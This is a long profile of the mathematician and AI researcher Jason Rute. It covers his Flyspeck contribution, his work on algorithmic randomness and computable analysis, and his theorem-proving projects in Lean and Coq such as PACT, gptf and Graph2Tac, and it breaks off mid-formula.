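# Jason Rute: from computable analysis to machine learning for theorem proving

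## Career from mathematics to AI research

Jason Rute is a mathematician and AI researcher who works on machine learning for theorem proving, which means building AI systems that write proofs a computer can check. Rute trained as a logician, worked on the mathematical theory of randomness until 2017, and then spent three and a half years as a data scientist in agriculture. Theorem proving became Rute's job only in late 2021, first at a laboratory that IBM runs with MIT and later at Mistral AI, a French AI company.

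Language models can write long mathematical arguments that read well but fail at a single step that takes an expert days to find. If the model writes in a formal language instead, a program can check every step, and researchers can use the result to train the next model. In a curriculum vitae from about 2024, Rute similarly writes that AI methods supply the intelligence and formal systems supply "the grounding needed for automatic evaluation and iterative improvement".

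Most of the dates below come from that curriculum vitae. The Flyspeck row is based on Rute's own later account, and the last row comes from Rute's Bluesky profile.

| Dates | Place | Degree or position |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 1999 – Aug 2004 | University of Wisconsin, Madison | B.S. in mechanical engineering, mathematics and philosophy |
| Before graduate school | Flyspeck project | Contributor |
| Sep 2008 – Aug 2013 | Carnegie Mellon University | M.S. and Ph.D. in mathematical sciences |
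| Feb – Jul 2013 | University of Hawaii, Manoa | Junior researcher |
| Sep 2013 – Jun 2017 | Pennsylvania State University | Research associate |
| Apr 2018 – Nov 2021 | CIBO Technologies | Lead data scientist |
| From Nov 2021 | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab | Postdoctoral research scientist |
| After IBM | Mistral AI | AI researcher |

Rute's curriculum vitae has no entry for the four years between Wisconsin and Carnegie Mellon. He first worked with a proof assistant during those years or just before them.

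### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of proofs that people or AI systems write in a formal language. The user states a theorem, which the program displays as a goal, meaning something still to prove. The user then gives commands called tactics. A tactic may finish the goal, replace it with simpler goals, or fail with an error message. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

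Take the claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, in Lean, the proof assistant of Rute's first machine-learning project. The claim looks too obvious to need a proof. But Lean's definition of addition works on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. That settles n + 0 immediately and leaves 0 + n open. Four tactics close the gap:

1. `induction n` splits the goal in two. One new goal is 0 + 0 = 0. The other is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and for this one the user may assume that 0 + k = k, a hypothesis with the label `ih`.
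2. `rfl` finishes the first goal. Lean computes both sides and gets 0 each time.
3. `rw [← Nat.add_assoc]` rewrites the second goal as (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1, using a known theorem about moving the brackets in a sum.
4. `rw [ih]` replaces 0 + k with k. The goal is now k + 1 = k + 1, which Lean closes without further help.

The name `Nat.add_assoc` in the third step refers to an entry in a formal library, a shared collection of definitions and theorems that other users have already put through the checker. Lean's main mathematical library is mathlib. A good library makes proofs much shorter if the user can find the right entry.

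Users can trust the result because only a small part of the program, the kernel, can declare something a theorem. HOL Light, the older assistant that Rute used first, has a kernel of a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). Every tactic, however elaborate, must get its result through those rules, so a faulty tactic can waste time but should not be able to produce a false theorem. But if the formal definitions differ from what the mathematician meant, the computer will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement.

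### Flyspeck

Flyspeck was the project to give a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the cannonball pyramid, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared in print nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification from the referees. By then Hales had begun Flyspeck so that proof assistants could check the entire proof instead of referees.

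The formal statement avoids any talk of limits. Let every ball have radius 1, and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two points of V lie at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for each such V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives the density, apart from some error at the container's edge. Dividing the right-hand side by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and c/r goes to 0 as r grows.

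The proof had four parts to check. The first, roughly 300 pages of ordinary mathematics, divided space into cells to reduce a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. It then showed that any counterexample would produce a certain kind of network of neighbours, called a "tame" plane graph. The second part was a computer enumeration of all such graphs, 18,762 in the final version.

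The third part ruled out the graphs one at a time. For each graph, a real arrangement of balls would have to satisfy certain nonlinear conditions, which the method weakens to linear ones that are much easier to refute. Hales and colleagues give a toy case. Suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y is at most 3 and at least 6, which is impossible. Flyspeck needed 43,078 such refutations. The last part proved several hundred nonlinear inequalities on which the rest of the argument depends. HOL Light did this with interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a rounded value. It proved every sum and product as a theorem, and the checking took about 5,000 processor-hours.

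Hales estimates that the whole project contains about half a million lines of proof script and took 20 work-years. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and rewrote much of the mathematics, so the theorem is now secure, but their work does not show that the 1998 proof as first written was free of error. The team considered the weakest point to be one statement about the tame graphs, which they translated by hand from a second proof assistant, Isabelle, into HOL Light.

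Rute's contribution to Flyspeck is known only in outline. The completion notice of 10 August 2014 lists Rute among eight people under "Text formalization", the part that translated the 300 pages of proof text into HOL Light, and Rute is listed among the official paper's 22 authors. Neither source attributes particular lemmas to Rute. The dates suggest an early and fairly small contribution. In the forum post *AI and theorem proving*, Rute (2019) describes having worked on Flyspeck "for a bit" before graduate school, which means before the autumn of 2008. Hales had started rebuilding the proof around a new way of dividing space in 2007, and major work on the text began only with a grant in 2008, so some of what Rute wrote may not have been kept.

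Rute writes in the same post that after Flyspeck he "lost interest in interactive theorem proving", but he doesn't say why. The daily work was laborious by Hales's account. Nearly every use of a known theorem required its exact name, much of the time went into looking names up, and Hales alone recorded about ten thousand searches.

### From mathematics to crop models

At Carnegie Mellon, Rute wrote a thesis, *Topics in algorithmic randomness and computable analysis*, under Jeremy Avigad, a logician and an outside adviser to Flyspeck. Rute then did research briefly in Hawaii and spent almost four years at Penn State, also teaching logic and coordinating a large calculus course there. Rute's papers from this period deal with what an algorithm can compute about probability and limits, and which individual points count as random.

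Rute left academic mathematics after the Penn State position ended in June 2017. The 2019 forum post describes Rute as "a former mathematician turned data scientist". The curriculum vitae has no entry for the ten months between June 2017 and April 2018, when Rute joined CIBO Technologies, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that simulates crops.

According to CIBO Technologies' *How CIBO Forecasts Crop Yield for an Entire Region* (2020), the company sampled fields in each county, took soil data from public sources, and inferred the usual planting dates, seed varieties and fertilizer use. It then reran the forecast as observed weather replaced predicted weather. Crop models have many settings that nobody can measure directly, such as how quickly a variety matures in warm weather. Rute improved the software that used Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate these settings. This method samples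 possible settings, favoring those that fit the recorded data, and produces a range of credible values rather than one best guess. Rute also managed a team of engineers, data scientists and agronomists who built a library of agricultural statistics.

One of Rute's two patents, *Correcting agronomic data from multiple passes through a farmable region*, with R. Richt and J. P. Skelton, addresses an error in harvest data. When a harvester crosses a strip it has already cut, its sensors correctly measure almost no crop. Software that assumes a single pass then records the land as poor, and a farmer may try to fix healthy soil. The method compares the place and time of each reading to find overlaps, and can subtract the second pass's area and crop from the totals. Where the raw readings are missing, it estimates them. If the machine collects a fraction E of the crop, the second pass should yield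 (1 − E)/E times as much as the first. With E at 0.95, a strip that gave 190 bushels an acre on the first pass would give about 10 on the second.

The other patent, with M. Devyver, is for classifying telephone calls with machine learning. It has no obvious link to farming and might come from the missing ten months, but Rute's CV lists no employer for it.

### The return to theorem proving

Rute returned to proof assistants as a hobby. In the May 2019 post on the Lean users' forum, Rute credited Lean and advances in AI with reviving the old interest, and claimed to be only "an interested outsider".

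Rute was following work on neural theorem provers, in which a neural network proposes proof steps or whole proofs and a proof assistant checks them. He describes the step-by-step version as a tree search, where each node is a set of open goals and each branch is a tactic. Given the goal 0 + n = n, a network might suggest `rfl`, `induction n` and a few other tactics. Lean runs them all. The search drops any that fail and continues from the new goals the others produce, with the network suggesting tactics for each, until some path has no goals left.

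The tree grows quickly. With ten suggestions for every goal, an eight-step proof is one path among a hundred million, so success depends almost entirely on the network ranking good steps near the top. Many tactics also need the name of a library theorem, as the third step of the Lean proof did. Finding the right theorem in a large library is called premise selection, and Hales spent his days doing it by hand. Networks can learn it from proofs that people have written, or by reinforcement learning, in which a finished proof earns a reward. Google's HOList, one of the early collections of human proofs for this purpose, included the Flyspeck library.

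Rute was soon contributing to the field. While still employed at CIBO, Rute extracted a large dataset of proof steps from mathlib and worked with OpenAI on a language model trained on it. In *Parting gift of my notes*, a farewell to the forum dated 1 November 2021, Rute (2021) wrote that because of "a new great opportunity" there would be fewer posts and perhaps less freedom to share ideas. Rute also shared a public folder of rough notes on AI for theorem proving, and thought the section on search was the most worth reading.

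The note does not name the opportunity, but Rute's job at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab began that same month. There Rute worked on a neural prover for Coq, another proof assistant, and on language models that write code and use tools. A shorter version of Rute's curriculum vitae mentions 15 papers and more than 30 talks, and still lists IBM as the current employer. On Bluesky, Rute lists IBM as a former employer and describes the work at Mistral AI as "Building AI for math and reasoning".

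## Research on algorithmic randomness and computable analysis

Many theorems of analysis hold at "almost every" point. In most of the mathematical papers he wrote at Carnegie Mellon and Penn State, Rute sought to determine exactly which points those are, in terms of what an algorithm can detect.

Lebesgue proved, for example, that an increasing function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a derivative at almost every point, meaning that intervals of total length as small as one likes can cover the exceptions. The exceptions depend on the function, and every point is an exception for some increasing function, such as one with a corner there. But there are only countably many computer programs, so there are only countably many computable functions, and their exceptions together still have total length zero. Every computable increasing function therefore has a derivative at almost every point in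 common, and one can ask which points these are.

The answers come from algorithmic randomness, the theory of what makes a single infinite sequence or point random. They also use computable analysis, the study of which real numbers, functions and limits an algorithm can approximate to any required precision. For example, a real number is computable if some program takes any n and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it.

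### Randomness as a failure to win bets

One definition of randomness uses a gambler who bets at fair odds on the bits of an infinite sequence. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and always stakes half the capital on the next bit being 0. A 0 multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a 1 halves it. After 20 zeros, the capital is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 units. It grows without bound on any sequence whose long-run share of zeros is above about 63 percent. On 010101..., this strategy loses a quarter of the capital every two bits, but betting on alternation would make the gambler rich.

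In general, a strategy is a function M that gives the capital after each finite string σ of bits. Fair odds mean that M(σ) is the average of M(σ0) and M(σ1). A sequence is computably random if no computable strategy wins unbounded capital on it. Each strategy wins unbounded capital only on a set of measure zero, so almost every sequence is computably random.

Martin-Löf randomness and Schnorr randomness are related notions defined with covers instead of bets. A Martin-Löf test is a program that lists, for each level n, intervals that cover a total length of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A point fails the test if the intervals cover it at every level, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no such test. A Schnorr test is a Martin-Löf test for which a program can also compute the exact length covered at each level. Every Martin-Löf random point is computably random, and every computably random point is Schnorr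 random, but neither converse holds.

The extra condition matters because a Martin-Löf test may go on adding intervals forever, with no way to compute how much length is still to come. A single Martin-Löf test can cover all the computable numbers between 0 and 1, but no Schnorr test can, because a program can use the lengths to find the gaps and compute a point that the test misses.

Rute's thesis matched several theorems to these notions. *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (Rute, 2018) sets out the results for functions of bounded variation, whose total rise and fall is finite. A point needs weaker randomness when the program has more information about the function.

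| What a program can compute | Points where every such function has a derivative | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| The function | Martin-Löf random | Demuth; Brattka, Miller and Nies |
| The function and its total variation | Computably random | Brattka, Miller and Nies, with a short extension by Rute |
| The function, and its derivative to any average precision | Schnorr random | Rute, in the thesis |

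### Where Fourier series converge

A Fourier series writes a function f on [−π, π] as a sum of waves. Its coefficients are c_n = (1/2π)∫f(t)e^(−int)dt, and its partial sum S_N adds the waves c_n e^(int) for n from −N to N. Lennart Carleson proved in 1966 that if |f|² has a finite integral, the partial sums converge to f almost everywhere. Richard Hunt extended this to functions in L^p, those for which |f|^p has a finite integral, for every p > 1.

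Franklin, McNicholl and Rute (2016), in *Algorithmic randomness and Fourier analysis*, identified the points with two theorems:

- If t is Schnorr random, p > 1 is computable and f is a computable vector in L^p, then the Fourier series of f converges at t.
- If t is not Schnorr random, then some computable function has a Fourier series that diverges at t.

A function f is a "computable vector" if a program can approximate it on average, finding for each k a finite sum of waves with rational coefficients whose L^p distance from f is below 2⁻ᵏ. A step function is a computable vector even though it is discontinuous. A computable function must be continuous, because a program has to be able to evaluate it at each point. The counterexamples in the second theorem therefore come from a much narrower class than the first theorem covers.

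The proof of the first theorem approximates f by a finite sum of waves τ with highest frequency N. The partial sums of τ stop changing at N, so any later change in the partial sums of f comes from the small remainder g = f − τ. An inequality of Charles Fefferman limits this change by bounding the integral of the largest partial sum of g at each point by a constant C times the L^p norm of g.

Suppose we want the partial sums of f to settle to within 1/8, except on a set of length 1/1024. The program picks τ within 2⁻¹⁶/C of f. The largest partial sum of the remainder then has integral at most 2⁻¹⁶, so it can exceed 1/32 only on a set of length at most 2⁻¹¹. Everywhere else, any two later partial sums differ by at most 1/16.

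A program can thus compute how many terms of the series are needed for any given precision. Franklin and colleagues add up the movement over successive blocks of the series, which gives a function T that is infinite wherever the series diverges. Because the program can compute how fast the movement shrinks, it can also compute the integral of T. By a theorem of Kenshi Miyabe, such a T is finite at every Schnorr random point.

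For the second theorem, suppose that t fails a Schnorr test. The main tool is a lemma based on a construction by Jean-Pierre Kahane and Yitzhak Katznelson. Given a suitable closed set G of small length |G|, a program can find a finite set of waves that cancel enough to keep their full sum below 1 in size everywhere, although at each point of G one of the partial sums reaches (1/4π) ln(2π/|G|).

Logarithms grow slowly, so the proof uses only the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of the test, where the length at level 2ⁿ is at most 2^(−2ⁿ). The program cuts this level into pieces numbered k = 0, 1, 2, ..., with lengths of at most about 2^(−2ⁿ⁺ᵏ). It divides the lemma's sum for each piece by 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁺¹. The resulting sums add up to a continuous function, yet each still has a partial sum above a fixed positive size on its own piece. Finally, the program shifts every sum to its own band of frequencies so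 that they cannot cancel one another. Since t lies in some piece at every level, the partial sums at t jump by the fixed amount again and again. The cutting depends on Schnorr's extra condition, because the program has to compute how much of a level is left in order to stop in the right place.

Carleson's theorem deals with one function at a time, and Kahane and Katznelson had shown that for any set of measure zero, some continuous function has a Fourier series that diverges on all of it. The new theorems give a single set of points at which the Fourier series of every computable f converges. As far as Franklin and colleagues knew, this was the first time a theorem of Fourier analysis had characterized a notion of randomness. For the first half, they take the hard estimate from Fefferman instead of reproving Carleson's theorem, and observe that the estimate is explicit enough for a program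 to use.

The paper also shows that at a Schnorr random point, the Fourier series of f converges to the value on which all computable approximations of f agree. This value has to be specified because an element of L^p has no definite value at a single point, since changing it on a set of measure zero makes no difference. For p = 1 Carleson's theorem fails, and Andrey Kolmogorov constructed a function whose Fourier series diverges everywhere. The averages of the partial sums still converge almost everywhere, and the Schnorr random points are again exactly those where this convergence holds for every computable function. One direction of that result comes from Rute's thesis.

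Franklin and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that other theorems will need Schnorr randomness if a program can compute the limit from the data. Theorems where a program can't always do so, such as the general ergodic theorem about long-run averages, are likely to need a stronger notion.

### The axioms behind dominated convergence

The dominated convergence theorem states that if functions f_n converge to f almost everywhere and a single integrable function bounds them all, then the integrals of f_n converge to the integral of f. In *Algorithmic randomness, reverse mathematics, and the dominated convergence theorem*, Avigad, Dean and Rute (2011) asked which axioms this theorem needs. Reverse mathematics starts from a weak base theory, in which roughly only computable objects have to exist, and looks for the exact axiom that makes a theorem provable. Stephen Simpson had conjectured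 that this axiom was "weak weak König's lemma", which is equivalent to the statement that every closed set of positive measure has a member.

The right axiom turned out to be strictly stronger. It says that if the intersection of a sequence of open sets has positive measure, then it has a member. This needs an axiom, even though it sounds obvious, because if only computable points exist, a set can have positive measure and no members.

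The short half of the proof uses the dominated convergence theorem to show that if shrinking open sets G₁, G₂, ... all have measure above some fixed δ > 0, then their intersection A has a member. From each G_i, take finitely many basic pieces with total measure above δ, and let f_i be 1 on those pieces and 0 elsewhere. Each f_i has integral above δ, and at any point outside A the f_i are eventually 0. If A were empty, the f_i would converge to 0 everywhere while their integrals did not, which contradicts the theorem.

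The axiom is also equivalent to the existence of points that stay random even against tests with access to the halting problem, together with a modest principle of arithmetic called Σ₂ collection. An earlier draft used a stronger induction principle, but Theodore Slaman showed Avigad and colleagues how to avoid it. These results apply to the version of the theorem in which f is given in advance. Xiaokang Yu had already shown that the version in which f must also be shown to exist needs a stronger axiom.

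### Betting in other probability spaces

Bets on bits suit infinite sequences, but it is less clear how to bet on a random point in the plane or a random path. In *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012), Rute divides the space by a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the point lies in a certain ball. The gambler bets on the answers. If μ(σ) is the probability of the answer string σ, fair odds now mean that

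M(σ0)μ(σ0) + M(σ1)μ(σ1) = M(σ)μ(σ).

No algorithm can decide for every real x whether x is less than 1/2, because when x = 1/2, no finite precision is enough to tell. Rute therefore requires only that a program can answer each such question outside a set of measure zero.

Rute proved that whether a point counts as random does not depend on which list of questions is used, as long as the questions are detailed enough to describe the space. Brattka, Miller and Nies had already proved this for the binary and ternary digits of a real number, but their proof uses derivatives, which general spaces lack. After reading a preprint, Dan Turetsky answered one of the paper's open questions. He showed that if some answer strings have probability zero, betting strategies whose capital is always defined and finite are not enough to characterize this kind of randomness.

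A computable map that preserves probabilities can turn a computably random point into one that isn't, though such maps always preserve Martin-Löf and Schnorr randomness. In a note for *Logic Blog 2014* (2015), Rute proved that every computably random point in the image of such a map comes from a computably random point in the source, which answered part of a question by Laurent Bienvenu and Christopher Porter. Rute continued this work in *When does randomness come from randomness?* (2015). *Schnorr randomness for noncomputable measures* (2016) treated probability laws that no program can compute.

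### Energy randomness

Some points are only partly random, and their dimension is roughly the amount of information they carry per binary digit. Kelty Allen, Bienvenu and Slaman used dimension to study when Brownian motion, a model of a random continuous path, can be at zero. They found that a time t is a zero of some Martin-Löf random path if its dimension is above 1/2, but of none if its dimension is below 1/2. They also asked whether a condition on complexity could describe the zero times exactly.

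In *Energy randomness* (2015), Miller and Rute proved a theorem of this kind for a closely related notion. Fix a computable s between 0 and 1. A sequence X is s-energy random if it is Martin-Löf random for some probability measure μ with finite energy, meaning that the sum of 2^(s|σ|)μ(σ)² over all finite strings σ is finite. Here |σ| is the length of σ, and μ(σ) is the probability that a sequence begins with it. A measure with finite energy must spread out its probability. For a fair coin and s = 1/2, the strings of length n together contribute 2^(−n/2), and the energy is about 3.4. If μ instead puts all its probability on one sequence, the strings of length n contribute 2^(n/2), and the energy is infinite.

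Miller and Rute proved that X is s-energy random exactly when

Σ 2^(sn − KM(X↾n)) < ∞, summed over all n.

KM(X↾n) is the "a priori complexity" of the first n bits of X, roughly the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to them by the best predictor that a computer can approximate from below. If X is a Martin-Löf random sequence with a 0 inserted after every bit, KM(X↾n) is about n/2, and the terms of the sum are about 2^((s − 1/2)n). The sum is finite for s below 1/2 and infinite at s = 1/2, so the theorem decides a borderline case that dimension alone leaves open.

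One direction of the proof is fairly direct. If X is random for μ, the complexity of its first n bits can fall below −log₂ μ(X↾n) by at most a constant, and the sum then converges because the energy is finite. The other direction uses capacity, a notion of size from the theory of electric charge. As a program discovers more of a set, the ideal distribution of weight on the set may require less weight in some regions, but an approximation from below can't reduce weight. Miller and Rute build a substitute whose weight never decreases in any region and whose total exceeds the ideal total by at most a constant factor.

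It's less clear which open questions this work settled. Miller and Rute describe their theorem only as "related to" the question about zero times, and leave the exact link to a later paper by Rute. They defer another problem to the same paper, the unproved converse of David Diamondstone and Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen's result that every sequence that is energy random for s = log₂(3/2), about 0.585, belongs to some random closed set. In his curriculum vitae, Rute credits the theory of randomness for capacities with "solving two open math questions". These two problems would fit, but he does not name the questions there or list the promised paper.

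### Conditional independence and other joint papers

Rute's 2019 conference paper with Nathanael Ackerman, Avigad, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy is the closest of his mathematical papers to statistics and machine learning. Its earlier version is *On the computability of graphons* (2018). The paper studies random networks whose probabilities do not change when the nodes are relabeled. A classical theorem says that any such network can be generated by giving each node a hidden random number and using a function of two nodes' numbers as the probability of a link between them. Once the function is known, the links are conditionally independent. The paper shows that a program may be able to generate the network even though no program can compute any such function. In some special cases a program can compute an approximate version, with an error as small as one likes but never zero. This matters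 for probabilistic programming, in which people write statistical models as programs and may want to expose such hidden structure.

Rute also wrote with Avigad on oscillation in the mean ergodic theorem, and with Avigad and Dean on another form of dominated convergence. Rute worked with Kjos-Hanssen and P. K. L. Nguyen on random points and the convergence of fair games in continuous time, and with Miyabe on when two random sequences are also random as a pair.

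### The surveys and later work

Rute summarizes the field in two survey chapters. The 2018 survey appeared in 2020 in a book edited by Johanna Franklin and Porter, and a handbook chapter with Mathieu Hoyrup, *Computable measure theory and algorithmic randomness*, followed in 2021. In the 2018 survey, Rute argues that Martin-Löf randomness is not the one correct notion, because natural theorems of analysis lead to several different ones. But he gives special weight to Schnorr randomness, partly for historical reasons.

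Mathematicians of the Russian constructive school held that all real numbers are computable. But intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover every computable number, so under the usual definition the unit interval would have length zero. L. E. J. Brouwer's 1919 measure theory already contained a solution, which was to accept only covers whose total length can be computed. These are the tests that Schnorr introduced half a century later. The objection to giving Schnorr randomness this role is practical. It is harder to work with than Martin-Löf randomness because it has no universal test that can replace all the others.

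*Local time of Martin-Lof Brownian motion* (2022) cites the thesis, and *Algorithmic randomness in harmonic analysis* (2026), by Franklin, Rodriguez and Rojas, directly extends the Fourier work. It studies the Poisson integral, which smoothly extends a function on a line to the half-plane above it, and shows that the Schnorr random points are also those at which this extension approaches the function's own value as it nears the line.

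Franklin and colleagues also state a Martin-Löf version of the Fourier theorem, for functions that a program can approximate without giving a rate of convergence. Their proof that the series diverges at every point that is not Martin-Löf random does not work as written. The function it constructs has a computable rate of convergence, so by the 2016 theorem its Fourier series converges at every Schnorr random point. This includes some points that are not Martin-Löf random, where the proof requires the series to diverge.

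## Training theorem provers for Lean and Coq

In the May 2019 forum essay on his view of the field, Rute compared the search through a tree of goals to a board game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses a neural network to rate the branches, so its search doesn't have to play every line to the end. Rute thought this would suit proofs too, because very few branches of the tree end in a finished proof.

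Many of the best provers of 2019 did not use neural networks, which were too slow. TacticToe, a prover for the HOL4 assistant, compared goals by features that its programmers had chosen by hand. Rute expected neural networks to outperform such methods eventually, because better suggestions shrink the search exponentially, while a slower network delays each step only by a constant factor. If a network reliably ranks the right tactic among its top three instead of its top ten, an eight-step proof is one of 6,561 paths instead of 100 million, so the search is faster even if each step takes a thousand times as long.

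In the essay, Rute also favored giving formulas to the network as graphs. As text, "for all x, x + 0 = x" and "for all y, y + 0 = y" are different strings with the same meaning. In a graph, an edge joins each variable to the quantifier that introduces it, so the variable needs no name. Rute reported that graph networks seemed to do better than networks built for strings, but were still new.

Rute expected modest uses to come first, such as filling in the obvious steps of a proof. Olympiad problems, automatic translation of research papers and hard research problems would come later, and discovering good definitions and interesting results would be among the last. That October he thought decades of research might still be needed, and a few months later Rute (2020) expected computer proving to advance slowly enough for mathematicians to adapt. Computer proving has advanced much faster than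 these posts suggest.

### Getting proof data out of Lean

In January 2020 Lean had no ready-made connection to machine-learning software. Rute (2020), in *ML for Lean*, listed what was missing and built a first link through the server that Lean runs for text editors. An outside program could send a goal and a tactic and get back the new goals. Each exchange took a tenth of a second, or about 7 milliseconds each when the program sent about 32 at once. But the goals that Lean prints are not always valid Lean input, so the program could not always send them back.

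In his list, Rute called recording human proofs optional and had no idea whether it would be hard, but it was done a year later. Recording is difficult because a Lean file contains the tactics but not the goals, which exist only while Lean runs the proof. In *LeanStep*, Rute describes a script that inserts tracing code into the function that runs each tactic and the code that reads a tactic's arguments. When Lean compiles mathlib, it then prints the goals before every step. In one recorded pair, the input is the hypothesis `h : p ∧ q` and the goal `q ∧ p`, and the output is the tactic `cases h with hp hq`, which splits `h` into its two halves.

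This produced 138,720 pairs from the 18,992 theorems (out of 42,079) that had tactic proofs. Rute and four collaborators trained models on 80 percent of the data and tested them on 3,279 other theorems. A language model with 50 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, proved 11.8 percent of them, compared with 11.0 percent for Lean's `tidy`, which tries a fixed list of tactics. A version of OpenAI's GPT-f with 3 billion parameters proved 24.7 percent, but a version four times as large proved only 25.7 percent.

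The larger model probably gained so little because it had too little training data. A big model soon memorizes a small dataset and stops improving on new goals. People could not quickly write many more proofs, since a megabyte of formal mathematics takes one person two and a half years, by one estimate from 2000.

### Co-training on Lean's internal proofs

Jesse Michael Han, Rute, Yuhuai Wu, Edward Ayers and Stanislas Polu developed PACT, a method for getting more training data from proofs that people had already written, and described it in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021).

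When a tactic proof succeeds, Lean stores it as a proof term, a single expression that the kernel checks. Take the theorem that if two integers a and b differ, then a − b is not 0. Leaving out some detail, its proof term is

λ (a b) (h : a ≠ b), λ (hab : a − b = 0), h (eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab).

The part in the last brackets uses a library theorem to turn a − b = 0 into a = b, which contradicts h. If we remove that part, Lean can determine the goal at the hole, a = b, and the hypotheses available there. The removed part is a correct proof of that goal. A program can do this at every point of every proof term in the library, and Han and colleagues made nine training tasks from the results.

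| Task | Input | Output | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next lemma | A goal | The library theorem to apply first | 2.5 million |
| Proof term | A goal | A complete term that proves it | 2.9 million |
| Skip-proof | A term with a hole | The missing part | 1.7 million |
| Type prediction | A term with a hole | What the missing part must prove | 1.7 million |
| Goal elaboration | A goal | The goal with all hidden detail written out | 346,000 |
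| Term elaboration | A proof term | The term with all hidden detail written out | 1.0 million |
| Premise classification | A goal and a library theorem | Whether the proof uses the theorem | 9.3 million |
| Local context | A goal and its hypotheses | The hypotheses that the proof uses | 2.0 million |
| Naming | A theorem | Its name in mathlib | 32,000 |

Together these come to about 21 million examples, against about 128,000 tactic steps in the same study.

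The main model was a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with 837 million parameters. It had already been trained on general web text and then on WebMath, a collection of research papers, mathematical questions and answers, and Python code. The team then trained it on a shuffled mix of the nine tasks and the tactic steps. A keyword in each example indicated the kind of output required.

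To prove a theorem, the system runs a tree search in which the model writes candidate tactics as text. Each round continues from the partial proof with the best score, and the search stops after 512 rounds or ten minutes.

For the main test, the team held out 3,071 theorems at random. The search tried to prove each one at its original place in the library, so it could not use later theorems.

| System | Theorems proved |
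|---|---|
| `tidy` | 9.9% |
| Model trained on tactic steps only | 32.2% |
| Model trained on the nine tasks, then on tactic steps | 44.0% |
| Model trained on everything together | 48.4% |

The tactic-only model performed best after 1 billion tokens (word fragments) of this training and then began to overfit, while the co-trained model kept improving for 71 billion. The extra tasks seem to do more than slow down memorization. The team tried a simpler way to slow it, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and this reached only 33.6 percent.

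The web text might have contained copies of mathlib. The team searched it for the names of the test theorems and found 595 of them. Leaving those theorems out, along with 160 whose names were too plain to search for, lowers the best score only to 47.4 percent.

Another weakness of a random split is that a proof in the training data may use a test theorem as a lemma. Han and colleagues therefore also tested on the 2,807 theorems that mathlib gained in the five weeks after they extracted the data. The co-trained model proved 37.1 percent of these and `tidy` proved 21.8 percent, a much smaller lead than on the random split. They did not run the tactic-only model on the new theorems, so the gain from co-training is known only for the random split.

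More than a third of the proofs found were shorter than the human ones, and 19 changes to mathlib credit GPT-f as a co-author. For instance, mathlib's proof that tan x = sin x / cos x for real x had treated two cases separately, while the model derived the formula in one step from the version for complex numbers.

Rute claims in *Jason Rute CV* to have extracted the tactic data, and the published code supports this. The recording program is under Rute's name, and the code for the nine tasks and the proof search is under Han's.

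These scores are now out of date. By 2024, models trained on data from *Lean4trace*, a tool that extracts training data from the newer Lean 4, had proved 58.0 percent of the theorems in a different held-out part of mathlib. The tool gets extra examples by splitting compound steps and trying Lean's automatic tactics at every goal.

### The suggestion tool

The project also gave Lean users a tactic called `gptf`. According to *lean-gptf*, a user types `gptf` in an unfinished proof, and Lean sends the current goal to a model on OpenAI's servers. Lean then tests the tactics the model suggests and displays the ones that work. Failed suggestions could also be useful, because the model tended to suggest long chains of rewrites, of which the first few were often right.

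Han opened the tool to users on 18 January 2021 (*Lean GPT-f beta*, 2021), and Rute announced a talk and demonstration for that March (*New Technologies in Mathematics Seminar at Harvard*, 2021). Polu shut the model down in February 2022, writing that it was trained on a very old copy of mathlib and had "rotted in many ways". In 2023, Rute told Jiang (2023), who wanted to replicate the work, that the code for producing the data was still available. *llmstep* (2023), a later suggestion tool that works with different language models, credits `gptf` as its inspiration.

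### New definitions in Coq

A model like the one behind `gptf` is trained on a library once, but people keep adding to the library. At IBM, Rute worked on a prover for Coq that could use definitions and theorems that were not in its training data. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák et al., 2024) describes the prover. Lasse Blaauwbroek, Miroslav Olšák and Rute contributed equally to the paper, and the other authors were Fidel Ivan Schaposnik Massolo, Jelle Piepenbrock and Vasily Pestun. The prover runs inside Tactician, Blaauwbroek's platform for machine learning in Coq.

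The data is a single graph of 120 Coq packages, each a collection of definitions and proofs on some subject. It has over 250 million nodes and covers 520,000 definitions, of which 266,000 are theorems. As in the 2019 essay, edges join variables to the places that introduce them. The graph is too big for a neural network, so the program cuts out a small piece for each definition, following the edges until they reach other definitions. The piece for f(x) = x + x has eight nodes, including one for + and one for the natural numbers, but not their definitions. For a theorem, the piece contains the statement but not the proof.

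Graph2Tac represents each definition as a vector, a list of 128 numbers. A table holds the vectors of the definitions in the training data. To process a piece of the graph, the network gives every node a starting vector, which for a definition comes from the table, and then updates all the nodes eight times. In simplified form, the new vector of node n is

Norm(xₙ + F(average of G(e, xₘ) over the neighbors m of n)),

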